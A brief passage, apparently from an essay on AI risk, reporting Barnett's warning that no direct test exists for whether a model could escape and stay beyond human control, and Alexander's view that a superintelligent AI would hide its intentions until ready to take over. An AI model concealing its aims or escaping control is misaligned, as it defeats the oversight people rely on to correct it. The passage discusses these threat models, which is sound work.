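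Barnett also warns that nobody knows how to identify the point of no return in advance. A buffer against misuse can begin with a trial that measures how much a model helps novices, but researchers have no equally direct test for whether a model could escape and stay beyond human control. Alexander expects a superintelligent AI to hide its intentions until it is ready to act. He considers takeover one of the few risks that society can't wait for a first disaster to address.
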